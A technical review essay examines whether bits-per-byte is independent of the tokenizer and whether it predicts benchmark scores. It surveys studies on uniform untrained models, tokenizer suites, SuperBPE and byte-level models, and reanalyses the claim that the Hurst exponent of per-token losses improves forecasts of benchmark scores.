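Dividing a model's loss by bytes instead of tokens puts models with different tokenizers on one scale. Many researchers also call BPB independent of the tokenizer. *TokEval*, for example, describes it as "a tokenizer-agnostic version of perplexity". But Delétang and colleagues had already found in 2023 that their models' compression changed with the vocabulary. They had expected the two effects of a larger vocabulary, fewer tokens and more possibilities for each token, to cancel out. Schaeffer and Koyejo directly tested whether BPB depends on the tokenizer, and whether it predicts benchmark scores when the tokenizer is the main thing that varies.

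### Models that have learned nothing

The test compares models before any training. A newly initialised model of a modern design gives nearly the same probability to every token in its vocabulary. With $V$ tokens, each one therefore costs about $\log_2 V$ bits, whatever the text. If the tokenizer splits a text of $B$ bytes into $N$ tokens, then

$$\text{BPB} = \frac{N}{B} \times \log_2 V.$$

As the vocabulary grows, the first factor falls and the second rises. Schaeffer and Koyejo measured the result for byte-pair encoding (BPE), the most common kind of tokenizer. BPE starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens into a new token. They built a BPE vocabulary from 10 gigabytes of educational web pages in English and calculated the BPB of a uniform model on other pages, at every vocabulary size up to about a million:

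| Vocabulary | Bits per token | Bytes per token | BPB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 8.0 | 1.0 | 8.00 |
| 24,114 | 14.6 | 4.5 | 3.24 |
| 1,048,576 | 20.0 | 5.1 | 3.93 |

BPB is lowest with a vocabulary of 24,114 tokens, although none of these models has learned anything. Doubling the vocabulary from there would lower BPB only if it cut the number of tokens in the text by more than 6.4%, and the remaining merges are too rare for that. The minimum is at a vocabulary of 8,271 tokens for code, 504 for Hindi and 117,360 for Russian. For Chinese, there was no minimum below a million.

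Even a model that gives every token the same probability assigns ordinary English a higher probability than random bytes, because BPE has already learned which strings are common and given them their own tokens. If the tokenizer instead cut text into blocks of $k$ bytes, it would have $256^k$ tokens, and the same model would have a BPB of exactly 8 for every $k$.

BPB is not strictly independent of the tokenizer, because an untrained model's BPB varies with the tokenizer it uses. However, the size of this initial difference is a poor guide to the difference after training. In *SuperBPE*, Liu, Hayase and colleagues (2025) built a tokenizer whose tokens can span several words. With a vocabulary of 200,000, an untrained model's BPB is 0.88 lower with their tokenizer than with ordinary BPE. After they trained models with 8 billion parameters, BPB was 0.002 higher with their tokenizer.

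### Three properties no metric can combine

A different metric would not solve the problem. Schaeffer and Koyejo consider three properties that someone comparing tokenizers might want:

- With the tokenizer fixed, the true distribution of text gets a better expected score than any other prediction.
- If two combinations of tokenizer and model give every text the same probability, they get the same score.
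- Untrained models get the same score as each other, whatever their tokenizers.

They prove that no metric has all three properties if the untrained models make different predictions. Call those models U and W, and suppose that text follows U's predictions. A model with U's tokenizer could make exactly the same predictions as W. This copy must score worse than U, because U's predictions are the true ones. It must also score the same as W, because it makes the same predictions. U therefore scores better than W, so the untrained models do not tie.

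BPB has the first two properties, but it does not give untrained models with different tokenizers the same score. Subtracting each tokenizer's untrained score would make them tie, but identical predictions could then get different scores. An untrained model with a good tokenizer predicts English better than one that reads single bytes, so someone who only wants to know how well a system predicts text has little reason to want a tie. The theorem is a problem for anyone who interprets a difference in BPB as a difference in what two models learned during training.

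### Eighty-five tokenizers on one network

Untrained models can also differ in BPB while getting the same benchmark score. With option-letter scoring, a uniform model gets 22.95% on MMLU at every vocabulary size, while its BPB on the correct letters ranges from 4.34 to 10.00. But forecasters work with trained models, so the models released alongside *TokEval* are more useful evidence. They share one 24-layer design and were trained on the same documents in the same order, with 85 different tokenizers.

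Schaeffer and Koyejo measured each model's BPB on the text of the benchmarks GSM8K, MBPP, HumanEval and BLiMP, including the problems and the reference answers. BLiMP tests whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a similar ungrammatical one. If lower BPB always meant a higher score, the correlation between BPB and score would be close to −1.

| Benchmark | Correlation of BPB with score | Spread between tokenizers, relative to repeated runs | Strongest correlation the noise allows |
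|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | +0.02 | 2.4 times | 0.90 |
| MBPP | −0.22 | 1.2 times | 0.51 |
| HumanEval | −0.28 | 1.6 times | 0.77 |
| GSM8K | −0.30 | 1.4 times | 0.66 |

The scores are noisy. On MBPP, they varied only slightly more between tokenizers than between two runs with the same tokenizer, so no measure could predict them well. Dividing each correlation by the strongest one possible given the noise gives a rough estimate of the underlying correlation: about −0.45 for GSM8K, −0.43 for MBPP and −0.36 for HumanEval. These are moderate, but much weaker than the −0.95 that Huang and colleagues found across released models. Noise cannot explain the result on BLiMP, which had the most reliable scores and no correlation.

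The models also differed in more than their tokenizer. A larger vocabulary needs more parameters, so the models ranged from 0.98 to 1.60 billion parameters. The same documents came to between 9.0 and 10.5 billion tokens, depending on the tokenizer.

Tomasz Limisiewicz, a researcher at Meta who uses BPB to compare tokenizers, replied that BPB should be measured on a held-out part of the pretraining mixture, where it gives a good early signal. When Schaeffer and Koyejo tried this on the same models, the rank correlation with GSM8K scores was −0.65, compared with −0.22 for BPB on the GSM8K text itself. They object that BPB on the held-out text can't be measuring how well a model predicts mathematics problems. That objection matters less to a forecaster, who only needs BPB to predict scores, and −0.65 is close to the limit of about 0.7 in magnitude set by noise in the GSM8K scores alone.

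However, BPB on that text predicted scores on only one of the four benchmarks. Its correlations with the other three, HumanEval, MBPP and BLiMP, were −0.26, −0.16 and +0.11. When Schaeffer and Koyejo measured BPB on multilingual text instead, models with worse BPB tended to do better on BLiMP and MBPP. An evaluator who didn't already have the benchmark scores would not have known which text to choose.

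### The bits that affect the answer

Schaeffer and Koyejo trace the weak correlations to the parts of an answer that BPB counts and accuracy ignores. Let $x$ be a multiple-choice prompt, $F$ the event that the model responds with one of the options, $c^*$ the correct option and $y^*$ its exact text. The number of bits needed to encode the correct answer is then a sum of three terms:

$$-\log_2 p(y^* \mid x) = \underbrace{-\log_2 p(F \mid x)}_{\text{format}} \; \underbrace{-\, \log_2 p(c^* \mid F, x)}_{\text{decision}} \; \underbrace{-\, \log_2 p(y^* \mid c^*, F, x)}_{\text{rendering}}.$$

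The format term measures, in bits, how unlikely the model is to give any of the listed options instead of some other text. The decision term measures how unlikely it is to choose the correct option when it gives one, and the rendering term measures how unlikely it is to word that option exactly as expected. Suppose the four options have a combined probability of 1/1,024, and the correct one has half of that. The format term is then 10 bits and the decision term is 1 bit. If further training makes all four options 64 times more likely, the format term falls by 6 bits and the decision term stays the same.

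The rendering term is zero when each option has only one accepted wording. It matters on GSM8K and the programming benchmarks, where many different solutions are correct. Nobody can calculate the split exactly on these benchmarks, because that would require summing the probabilities of every correct solution.

The uniform model shows how large the format term can be. The correct answers on MMLU average 44.3 bytes. With a vocabulary of 39,000 tokens, the size that minimises BPB on this text, encoding one answer takes about 135 bits, of which about 95 are format and 40 are decision. The decision term is large because the model assigns much higher probability to whichever option has the fewest tokens. Enlarging the vocabulary to a million tokens adds 28 bits, 20 of them format, while accuracy stays at chance.

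To see whether the same holds after training, Schaeffer and Koyejo analysed 49 models, 33 from the *TokEval* release and 16 from TokSuite, a project that trained one model design with 14 existing tokenizers. They scored each model on MMLU, ARC-Easy, HellaSwag and GPQA (graduate-level science questions), using both option letters and answer text. For each of the 16 combinations of benchmark, format and set of models, they estimated how much the decision term changes per unit difference in BPB between tokenizers.

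The decision term accounted for less than half of the difference in BPB in all 16 cases, and for only 3 to 4% on ARC-Easy answer text. The format term accounted for the rest. Some of the format term may still reflect ability, since this calculation doesn't credit a model for giving a high probability to a correct paraphrase.

An evaluator who has scored a multiple-choice benchmark already has the probability of every option and can calculate the decision term without running the model again. Among the *TokEval* models, the decision term's rank correlation with accuracy on ARC-Easy was −0.89, compared with −0.37 for answer BPB. On HellaSwag the correlations were −0.94 and −0.81, and on MMLU both were close to −0.45.

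HellaSwag was also where the decision term came closest to half of the BPB difference. People wrote the correct endings and an older language model wrote the wrong ones, so a model that predicts human writing better has an advantage even without the passage. The models chose the correct ending 31% of the time without the passage and 36% with it, compared with 25% for guessing.

### A correlation produced by model size

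Some researchers use unigram-normalised loss instead of BPB. It measures how much better a model predicts each token than a baseline that uses only token frequencies. Tao, Liu and colleagues (2024) used it in *Scaling Laws with Vocabulary* to work out how large a model's vocabulary should be. To support the measure, they reported that it had a correlation of 0.989 with bits per character (BPC) across their models.

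The two measures have a simple relation. If $\text{BPB}_u$ is the baseline's bits-per-byte, the unigram-normalised loss in bits is

$$\mathcal{L}_u = \frac{B}{N}\,(\text{BPB} - \text{BPB}_u).$$

Tao and colleagues' loss, for which lower is better, is usually negative because the model does better than the baseline. This measure also depends on the tokenizer, because changing the tokenizer changes the baseline and the number of bytes per token as well as the model's own BPB.

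Schaeffer and Koyejo took the 56 data points from the published chart and worked out each one's model size. The sizes ranged from 33 million to 1.13 billion parameters, excluding vocabulary parameters. The high correlation came from confounding by size. Among models of the same size but with different vocabularies, the correlation ranged from −0.61 to +0.48. When they controlled for size by subtracting each size's average from both measures, the overall correlation was 0.057.

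Which vocabulary size looks best depends on the measure. At every model size, bits per character (BPC) was lowest with the largest vocabulary tested, 96,256 tokens. Unigram-normalised loss was lowest with a vocabulary somewhere between 10,240 and 48,128 tokens.

Benchmark scores don't settle which is right. Tao and colleagues compared a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens to one with 35,000, the size they predicted would be best, and the second scored 0.6 points higher on average. But they trained only one model at each size, and their formula predicts almost identical losses for the two. Schaeffer and Koyejo also found a units error in the released fitting code. Correcting it lowers the predicted best vocabulary for that budget to about 20,000.

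### Tokens longer than a word

*SuperBPE* reports the best-known case in which BPB and benchmark scores rank two tokenizers differently. Ordinary BPE never merges across a space, so "by the way" takes at least three tokens. SuperBPE removes this restriction late in building the vocabulary, so common phrases can become single tokens. Liu and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter models, one with each tokenizer, using the same amount of compute and the same vocabulary size. The SuperBPE model had a slightly worse BPB than the BPE model (0.7482 compared with 0.7465) but a higher average score over 30 tasks (43.8% compared with 39.8%).

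Liu and colleagues found that the SuperBPE model had fewer tokens with very low loss and fewer with very high loss than the other model. It had fewer low-loss tokens partly because very common words such as "the" and "of" had been merged into longer tokens. Excluding just "the", "of" and "to" reversed the ranking and put SuperBPE ahead by 0.02 BPB. They suggest that benchmarks mostly test the hard tokens, on which SuperBPE did better.

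The pattern of gains suggests another explanation. Almost all of the improvement came from the 12 multiple-choice tasks, where the average gain was nearly 10 points. On the other 18 tasks, where the model writes its answer, the average gain calculated from the published scores was about 0.3 points. The two models were nearly equal on TriviaQA (60.6% and 61.3%) and GSM8K (6.4% and 6.7%). On HellaSwag they scored 29.7% and 33.7%, not far above chance. *Beyond Text Compression* (Lotz, Lopes and colleagues, 2025) reports about 60% on HellaSwag for models a third of the size, scored by comparing the probabilities of the endings.

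So the SuperBPE model may mainly have been better at the multiple-choice format, an ability that tends to appear abruptly during training. If so, BPB predicted the written answers about right, where the models hardly differed, but missed a large difference in a more specific skill. With only one run for each tokenizer, it is hard to say how much of that difference the tokenizer caused.

### Models that read bytes

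Some models have no tokenizer and predict one byte at a time. BPB is the obvious way to compare them with token models. Four comparisons from 2026 show how much the result depends on what the researchers hold equal.

Maliyawala and Lisal (2026), in *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data*, trained a byte model and a token model, each with about 350 million parameters, on the same 10 billion bytes in the same order. The byte model's BPB was higher than the token model's by 4.9% on ordinary text, 6.1% on mathematics and 9.3% on code. The token model also did better on factual recall, PIQA and ARC-Easy. The byte model scored higher on a character-manipulation test, 53.7% to 40.0%, and the two tied on the other tasks.

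Maliyawala and Lisal's result for code depended on the size of the window. When both models predicted the same bytes with the same preceding text, the token model scored 0.600 BPB and the byte model scored 0.656. When they gave the token model windows longer than any it had seen in training, its BPB rose to 0.843, and the byte model seemed to be well ahead.

*The Efficiency Gap in Byte Modeling* (Lee, Yan and colleagues, 2026) instead compared byte and token models at equal computation. Byte models needed 7.9 times as much computation as token models to reach a BPB of 1.0, but only 2.3 times as much to reach 0.8. If the trend continues, the two would be equally efficient at about $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations. For a given amount of training text, the two had almost the same BPB. Even so, with equal text and 717 million parameters each, the token model averaged 46.2% on seven benchmarks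 and the byte model 44.2%.

*Breaking the Token Ceiling* (Marathe, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2026) compares byte and token models with about a billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion bytes. The token models were ahead on both BPB and benchmarks when computation was limited, but they then levelled off while the byte models kept improving and overtook them. The fitted curves approach 0.957 BPB for token models and 0.897 for byte models. The byte models overtook partly because they run once for every byte, and so spend almost five times as much computation on the same text. BPB and benchmark scores showed the same broad trend, but Marathe and colleagues concluded that BPB does not allow a fair comparison between models with different tokenization.

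Wang and colleagues provide some support for that view. Their byte models had lower BPB than token models with the same number of parameters, but higher BPB for the same amount of computation. They then had the token models pass the text through the same layers four times. This closed most of the BPB gap at equal size, and the token models scored higher than the byte models on question answering despite slightly higher BPB. On CUTE, a test of manipulating letters and words, the ordinary one-billion-parameter models scored 99.6% with bytes and 76.4% with tokens, so no single average could predict both results.

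### Why tokenizers barely move the loss-to-loss curves

BPB is still a good measure of prediction. Liu and colleagues, whose own models showed the disagreement, defend it by arguing that total loss is the number of bits needed to reconstruct a text, which means the same thing for every model. Schaeffer and Koyejo agree that BPB measures this well. By this measure, an advantage that comes from the tokenizer is a real advantage of the whole system, like one that comes from a better architecture.

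In *Compute Optimal Tokenization*, Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) trained 1,308 models with tokens of different average lengths and used BPB to find which set-up encodes text best for a given amount of computation. The best ratio of training text to model size stayed close to 60 bytes per parameter whether tokens were short or long. A developer who adopts longer tokens should therefore keep bytes per parameter the same, rather than tokens per parameter. These BPB results don't establish whether the set-up that encodes text best also gives the best benchmark scores.

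Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that changing the tokenizer hardly moves the curve from loss on general text to loss on benchmark answers. This is compatible with the weak correlations because both axes of the curve are losses. If a new tokenizer lets a model encode all text in fewer bits, including the benchmark answers, the model moves along the curve. Most of the change in answer loss can then be in the format term, which has no effect on accuracy.

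Their curves cover a wide range of losses, from models of very different sizes at many stages of training, and changing the tokenizer shifted the curves by about 0.005 BPB on average. This shift is negligible compared with the effect of making a model ten times larger, but it is three times the gap between the BPE and SuperBPE models. So a relation can be accurate enough to predict how a larger model will perform but too imprecise for choosing between two tokenizers.

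On English tasks, benchmark scores often differ little between tokenizers. Lotz and colleagues trained models with six existing tokenizers, and at 2.7 billion parameters their averages on four reasoning benchmarks all fell between 54.7% and 56.3%. The ranking of the tokenizers at 350 million parameters poorly predicted their ranking at the larger size. When scores differ this little, even a good predictor will correlate weakly with them.

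When the models were fine-tuned to translate between English and four other languages, however, the tokenizers ranked in nearly the same order at both model sizes, and the differences were large. A 350-million-parameter model with a multilingual tokenizer translated better than a 2.7-billion-parameter model with GPT-2's English-centred one. The models in the loss-to-loss study were trained mainly on English text, so its result is weak evidence that the tokenizer can be ignored in other languages.

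## Adding measures of long-range dependence

BPB depends only on the total number of bits a model needs to encode a text, so it ignores the order in which the easy and hard parts come. A model that predicts every tenth word poorly can have the same BPB as one that predicts whole paragraphs poorly and the rest well. Alabdulmohsin, Tran and Dehghani (2024) argued in *Fractal Patterns May Illuminate the Success of Next-Token Prediction* that this order contains extra information about a model, and that the Hurst exponent, a number describing the order, improves forecasts of benchmark scores. Their measure combining BPB with the Hurst exponent fits the scores better than BPB alone, but most of the improvement seems to come from using the reciprocal of BPB, not from the Hurst exponent.

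### From a document to a running sum

The calculation starts from the quantity that BPB adds up, the number of bits $z_t$ a model uses to encode each token of a document. For their main analysis of language, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues computed these values on text from The Pile, using the largest model in PaLM 2, a family of language models that Google released in 2023. They kept only documents longer than about 4,000 tokens and used roughly the first 2,000 tokens of each, so that the end of a document or of the model's context window would not affect the result. Eight kinds of text had more than 1,000 such documents.

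The next step is to normalise the costs by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation:

$$x_t = \frac{z_t - \bar z}{\sigma_z}.$$

If every token took twice as many bits to encode, BPB would double but the values of $x_t$ would stay the same. Normalising therefore removes the information that BPB measures and leaves only the pattern of variation across tokens.

The last step is to add up the normalised token losses, giving a running sum $X_t = x_0 + x_1 + \dots + x_t$. The sum rises through passages that are harder than average for the model and falls through easier ones. If hard and easy tokens came in random order, $X_t$ would be a random walk. The exponents below describe how far $X_t$ departs from a random walk.

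### The self-similarity exponent

A process is self-similar if a short stretch of it, suitably enlarged, looks statistically like a long one. Formally, $X_{\tau t}$ has the same distribution as $\tau^S X_t$, where $S$ is the self-similarity exponent, also known as the Hölder exponent. When time is scaled by a factor of $\tau$, the values scale by $\tau^S$.

To estimate $S$, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues counted how often the running sum returns almost exactly to an earlier value after $\tau$ tokens:

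$$p_\epsilon(\tau) = \Pr\big(|X_{t+\tau} - X_t| \le \epsilon\big) \propto \tau^{-S},$$

with $\epsilon = 0.005$. The further the sum tends to wander in $\tau$ tokens, the less likely it is to end up where it started. On a plot with logarithmic scales, the points should fall on a straight line with slope $-S$, and they did. The median over the eight kinds of text was $0.59 \pm 0.08$. At that value, a gap ten times as long makes a near-return about a quarter as likely. For a random walk $S$ is 0.5, and a near-return becomes about a third as likely.

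### A rescaled range by hand

The Hurst exponent $H$ measures how strongly per-token losses cluster over long distances. The hydrologist H. E. Hurst developed it in 1951 while studying the Nile. It is usually estimated from the rescaled range. To compute this for a stretch of $n$ tokens, one subtracts the average loss from each token's loss and keeps a running sum of the differences. The range $R(n)$ is the gap between the sum's highest and lowest values, and dividing it by the standard deviation $\sigma(n)$ of the losses gives the rescaled range.

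Suppose eight tokens cost 5, 7, 6, 6, 2, 1, 3 and 2 bits. The average is 4.

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost (bits) | 5 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Difference from average | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | −2 | −3 | −1 | −2 |
| Sum so far | 1 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The sum ranges from 0 to 8, so $R = 8$. The squared differences total 36, which gives a standard deviation of $\sqrt{36/8} = 2.12$ and a rescaled range of $8/2.12 = 3.77$.

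If the same token losses come in the order 5, 2, 7, 1, 6, 3, 6, 2, their differences from the mean are 1, −2, 3, −3, 2, −1, 2 and −2, and the running sum is 1, −1, 2, −1, 1, 0, 2, 0. The sum stays between −1 and 2, so the range is 3 and the rescaled range is 1.41. The total loss is unchanged, so the two texts have the same BPB if they have the same number of bytes, even though hard tokens cluster in the first and alternate with easy tokens in the second.

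A single rescaled range does not give $H$. The evaluator repeats the calculation for stretches of many lengths and fits

$$\frac{R(n)}{\sigma(n)} \propto n^{H}.$$

If the rescaled range grows fivefold when the stretch becomes ten times longer, $H$ is $\log 5 / \log 10 = 0.70$. If the costs are independent of one another, it grows only 3.2-fold and $H$ is 0.5. (This is the textbook version. The formula printed in the paper subtracts the average up to each token, instead of the average of the whole stretch.)

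Alabdulmohsin and colleagues found $H = 0.70 \pm 0.09$ over all the text combined. $H$ is also related to $\rho_n$, the correlation between the numbers of bits needed to encode tokens $n$ places apart. If $\rho_n$ falls as $n^{-\beta}$, then $H = 1 - \beta/2$, so an $H$ of 0.70 corresponds to $\beta = 0.6$. The correlation at 1,000 tokens would then be about a quarter of the correlation at 100. Correlations that fall this slowly have an infinite sum, which is what long-range dependence means.

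### Fractal dimension and the Joseph exponent

The fractal dimension $D$ describes how rough a curve is at small scales. A smooth line has a dimension of 1, and a curve jagged enough to fill an area has a dimension of 2. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues computed it as $D = 2 - S$, which gives 1.41 for language. Because $D$ is calculated from $S$ alone, it adds no information to a forecast that already uses $S$.

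The Joseph exponent $J$, named after the seven fat and seven lean years in the Bible, measures burstiness. It describes how fast the standard deviation of $X_{t+\tau} - X_t$ grows with the gap:

$$\sigma_\tau \propto \tau^{J}.$$

The table gives the three exponents for each kind of text, measured with the largest PaLM 2 model.

| Text | $S$ | $H$ | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText2 (web pages) | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.46 |
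| Pile-CC (web pages) | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Wikipedia | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| FreeLaw (legal texts) | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| PubMed (medical research) | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| ArXiv (scientific papers) | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| GitHub (code) | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| DM Mathematics (question lists) | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.28 |

The mathematics result is a useful check on the method. Each mathematics document is a list of unrelated questions, such as the square root of 211,269 to the nearest integer followed by another square root. How hard one question is for the model doesn't affect how hard it finds questions much further down the list, so $H$ should be 0.50, the value for no long-range dependence, and it was. Code had the highest $H$, at 0.79.

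The Joseph exponent is harder to reconcile with the rest. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues note that with long-range dependence the variance of the running sum should grow as $n^{2H}$, so its standard deviation should grow as $n^{H}$, or roughly $n^{0.7}$. The measured growth was $\tau^{0.49}$, about what independent token losses would produce. They treat the exponents as separate quantities that agree only in an idealised process. Normalising each document could explain part of the gap, because it forces the running sum back to zero at the end and so limits how far the sum can move from zero. An evaluator could test the estimate of $H$ by shuffling the token losses within each document and estimating it again. If the shuffled losses still gave an $H$ well above 0.5, the method would be overstating the dependence.

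### The prediction test

To test whether the exponents help predict benchmark scores, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues measured them with 12 base models, all from Google. Four were T5 models with 110 million to 5 billion parameters, which the team trained on C4. Three were PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. The other five were PaLM 2 models, labelled XXS to L in size. The team took the median of each exponent over the eight kinds of text and scored every model on BBH, MMLU and GSM8K, with prompts of at most 2,048 tokens.

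The median $H$ ranged only from 0.64 to 0.69, but it rose as BPB fell, with a correlation of 0.83 in magnitude. The researchers found this surprising, since normalising removes the average cost before the calculation of $H$ begins. They then combined the two into one score, using the reciprocal of BPB so that higher is better for both:

$$H_B = \frac{1}{\text{BPB}} + H.$$

For each benchmark they fitted a straight line from one predictor to the 12 scores, and reported the adjusted $R^2$. Ordinary $R^2$ is the share of the variation in scores that the line accounts for. The adjusted version subtracts a penalty for the number of inputs $p$, given $n$ models:

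$$R^2_{\text{adj}} = 1 - (1 - R^2)\,\frac{n-1}{n-p-1}.$$

In the table, "with reasoning" means that the prompt had the model write out its steps before answering.

| Benchmark | BPB | $H$ | $H_B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH, no examples | 0.785 | 0.841 | 0.883 |
| BBH, 3 examples | 0.767 | 0.895 | 0.926 |
| BBH, 3 examples, with reasoning | 0.881 | 0.892 | 0.979 |
| MMLU, no examples | 0.653 | 0.831 | 0.825 |
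| MMLU, 5 examples | 0.660 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| GSM8K, 8 examples, with reasoning | 0.654 | 0.867 | 0.851 |

The paper's introduction summarizes this as a rise from approximately 0.65 with BPB to over 0.86 with the new metric. No row has quite that pair of values for BPB and $H_B$. The nearest is GSM8K, where $H_B$ reached 0.851 and $H$ alone 0.867. On GSM8K and both versions of MMLU, $H$ did slightly better without BPB than with it. Adding either of the other exponents, $S$ or $J$, to BPB left the adjusted $R^2$ about the same or lower, and $S$ was unrelated to the scores.

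Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tested whether training on longer stretches of text produces better models, as the importance of long-range dependence might suggest. They trained three one-billion-parameter T5 models on 100 billion tokens each, with context windows of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. As the window grew, the combined score on BBH, MMLU and GSM8K went from 15.6 to 15.5 to 14.7, and the score on BBH with reasoning fell from 16.9 to 7.1. They report this as a negative result. It is not strong evidence against longer contexts, because models this small scored close to chance on MMLU and solved fewer than 2% of the GSM8K problems, and the prompts were too short to need a long context.

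### How much of the gain comes from H

$H_B$ differs from BPB in two ways. It adds $H$, and it replaces BPB with its reciprocal. The published comparison has no column for the reciprocal alone, but the paper lists every model's BPB, exponents and scores, so it is possible to separate the two changes:

| Benchmark | BPB | 1/BPB | 1/BPB + $H$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 5 examples | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
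| GSM8K | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| BBH, 3 examples, with reasoning | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

These adjusted $R^2$ values are slightly lower than the published ones, probably because the paper's regressions used the median BPB over eight kinds of text, while its table of scores gives BPB for The Pile as a whole, rounded to two decimals. Still, over 90% of the improvement comes from taking the reciprocal, which requires no measure of long-range dependence.

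The reason is that $H$ hardly affects the sum. Across the 12 models, $1/\text{BPB}$ ranges from 0.90 to 1.64, a spread of 0.74, while $H$ varies by only about 0.05. The equal weights in the formula are also arbitrary. Measuring the loss in nats instead of bits would multiply the first term by 1.44 and leave $H$ unchanged, so the same models would get different relative scores.

Taking the reciprocal helps because the same drop in BPB raises $1/\text{BPB}$ more when BPB is already low. Going from a BPB of 1.11 to 1.00 raises $1/\text{BPB}$ by 0.10, while going from 0.70 to 0.61 raises it by 0.21. MMLU scores did not change over the first range and rose by 24 points over the second. Any curve that starts flat and then climbs, such as the usual sigmoid from loss to accuracy, would have a similar advantage over a straight line.

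A formula that gives $H$ almost no weight is not a fair test of it. Fitting separate weights for $1/\text{BPB}$ and $H$ gives an adjusted $R^2$ of about 0.82 on MMLU, 0.81 on GSM8K and 0.97 on BBH with reasoning. With 12 models, the contribution of $H$ on MMLU and GSM8K could easily be chance. Its contribution on BBH is harder to attribute to chance, with a p-value of about 0.03, but rounding matters here because $H$ is published to only two decimals and its values span only 0.05.

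$H$ alone predicts MMLU and GSM8K scores well simply because it happens to stay flat where the scores do. The four T5 models all had an $H$ of about 0.64, and all scored at chance on MMLU and close to zero on GSM8K, even though their BPB improved from 1.11 to 0.85. A linear fit on BPB has to predict rising scores for these models, while a linear fit on $H$ can predict nearly constant ones. This is the same problem of scores staying at chance while loss improves.

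Among the six models that scored clearly above chance on MMLU, BPB had a correlation of −0.98 with the MMLU score and −0.99 with the GSM8K score, compared with 0.92 and 0.93 for $H$. Six models from two related families are a small sample, and the rounding puts $H$ at a disadvantage. But these scores give no evidence that BPB needed to be supplemented once the models could do the tasks.

The T5 models did improve on BBH with reasoning, where their scores rose from 5.7 to 10.0, 13.2 and 18.1 as they got larger. BPB fell as the scores rose, but $H$ stayed the same.

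### Size, families and held-out models

Model size does not explain $H$ in any simple way. Among the T5 models, $H$ stayed the same across a 45-fold increase in parameters. Among the PaLM models, it rose from 0.66 at 8 billion parameters to 0.68 at 540 billion, and in PaLM 2 it rose with almost every step up in size. Testing for confounding by size with a partial correlation requires a parameter count for every model, and the paper gives none for PaLM 2.

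The model family may be the more important confounder. Among the eight PaLM and PaLM 2 models, $H$ and BPB have a correlation of about −0.98, so $H$ adds very little to BPB. Among the T5 models, $H$ is almost constant, so it adds nothing. Most of $H$'s contribution therefore comes from the difference between the two groups, which differ in much besides ability. The researchers trained the T5 models on web text alone, in sequences of 1,024 tokens, and then measured $H$ over about 2,000 tokens. Part of the T5 models' lower $H$ could come from inputs longer than those they had seen in training.

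$H$ also does not rise with ability on every kind of text. Between the smallest T5 model and the largest PaLM 2 model, it rose from 0.62 to 0.74 on Wikipedia, stayed at 0.65 on PubMed, and fell from 0.82 to 0.79 on code. The median does not show these differences. The rise on Wikipedia may partly reflect memorisation. The largest PaLM 2 model's loss there was 0.37 nats per token lower than the next largest model's, compared with a gap of 0.13 on OpenWebText2, and a memorised article would produce the kind of long, easily predicted stretch that raises $H$.

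The paper fits its lines to all 12 models and reports no forecast for a model left out of the fit. The adjusted $R^2$ doesn't make up for this, because it penalizes the number of inputs but not the freedom to choose the reciprocal, the weights, the median or one exponent out of several. A convincing test would use many more models from several developers, fit BPB with a suitable curve, and check whether adding $H$ reduces the error on a model family left out of the fit.

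*On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization* (2024) examined a related measure, the fractal dimension of a network's path through training, which earlier work had linked to how well the network performs on new data. Differences in hyperparameters confounded the correlation, and the measure failed for networks trained from poor starting points. Fractal dimension is a different quantity from $H$, but it had looked promising for a similar reason.

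### Later work on the same exponents

The closest thing to a follow-up is *A Tale of Two Structures* (Alabdulmohsin and Steiner, 2025), which has the same first author but measures $S$ and $H$ on text written by models. Alabdulmohsin and Steiner generated more than 240,000 articles with Gemini 1.0 Pro, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B, matched each with a human original, and used the same three models to compute the loss on each token. They did not repeat the regression on benchmark scores.

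Text from the models tended to have a higher $H$ than human text, and larger base models came closer to the human value. When Gemini 1.0 Pro graded the articles, those with a higher $H$ tended to get lower grades, and $H$ predicted the average grade much better than perplexity did. A poor article can be easy to predict. If it repeats one sentence over and over, each repetition is easier to predict than the last, so its perplexity is very low, but its $H$ approaches 1.

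So a higher $H$ went with better models in 2024, when it was measured on human text that a model read, and with worse writing in 2025, when it was measured on text that a model wrote. These results are compatible, but an evaluator can't treat a higher $H$ as better without saying whose text it describes. Alabdulmohsin and Steiner also had to cut every article to 400 tokens, which made their estimates less accurate. They warn that the exponents describe collections of documents and may be unreliable for a single document.

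*Evaluating Text Humanlikeness via Self-Similarity Exponent* (Pershin, 2025) provides some independent support for the value of $S$, reporting 0.57 for human text, close to the original paper's 0.59. Text from Qwen base models had higher values, and instruction tuning brought them closer to the human value. By contrast, Alabdulmohsin and Steiner had earlier found that instruction tuning made no difference to $S$.

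The strongest evidence that language is self-similar comes from a different measurement. Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, measured directly how much distant text helps a model. They chose a position in a long document, gave the model only the $C$ bytes before it, and scored the next 32 tokens. Then they doubled the context and scored the same tokens again. If language has the same structure at every scale, the saving from each doubling should follow a power law,

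$$\Delta(C \to 2C) \propto C^{-\eta}.$$

The power law held over three orders of magnitude, on 500 books and 500 scientific documents, with an exponent $\eta$ between 0.27 and 0.38. At $\eta = 0.3$, each doubling of the context helps about 81% as much as the one before. More context helped at every distance tested.

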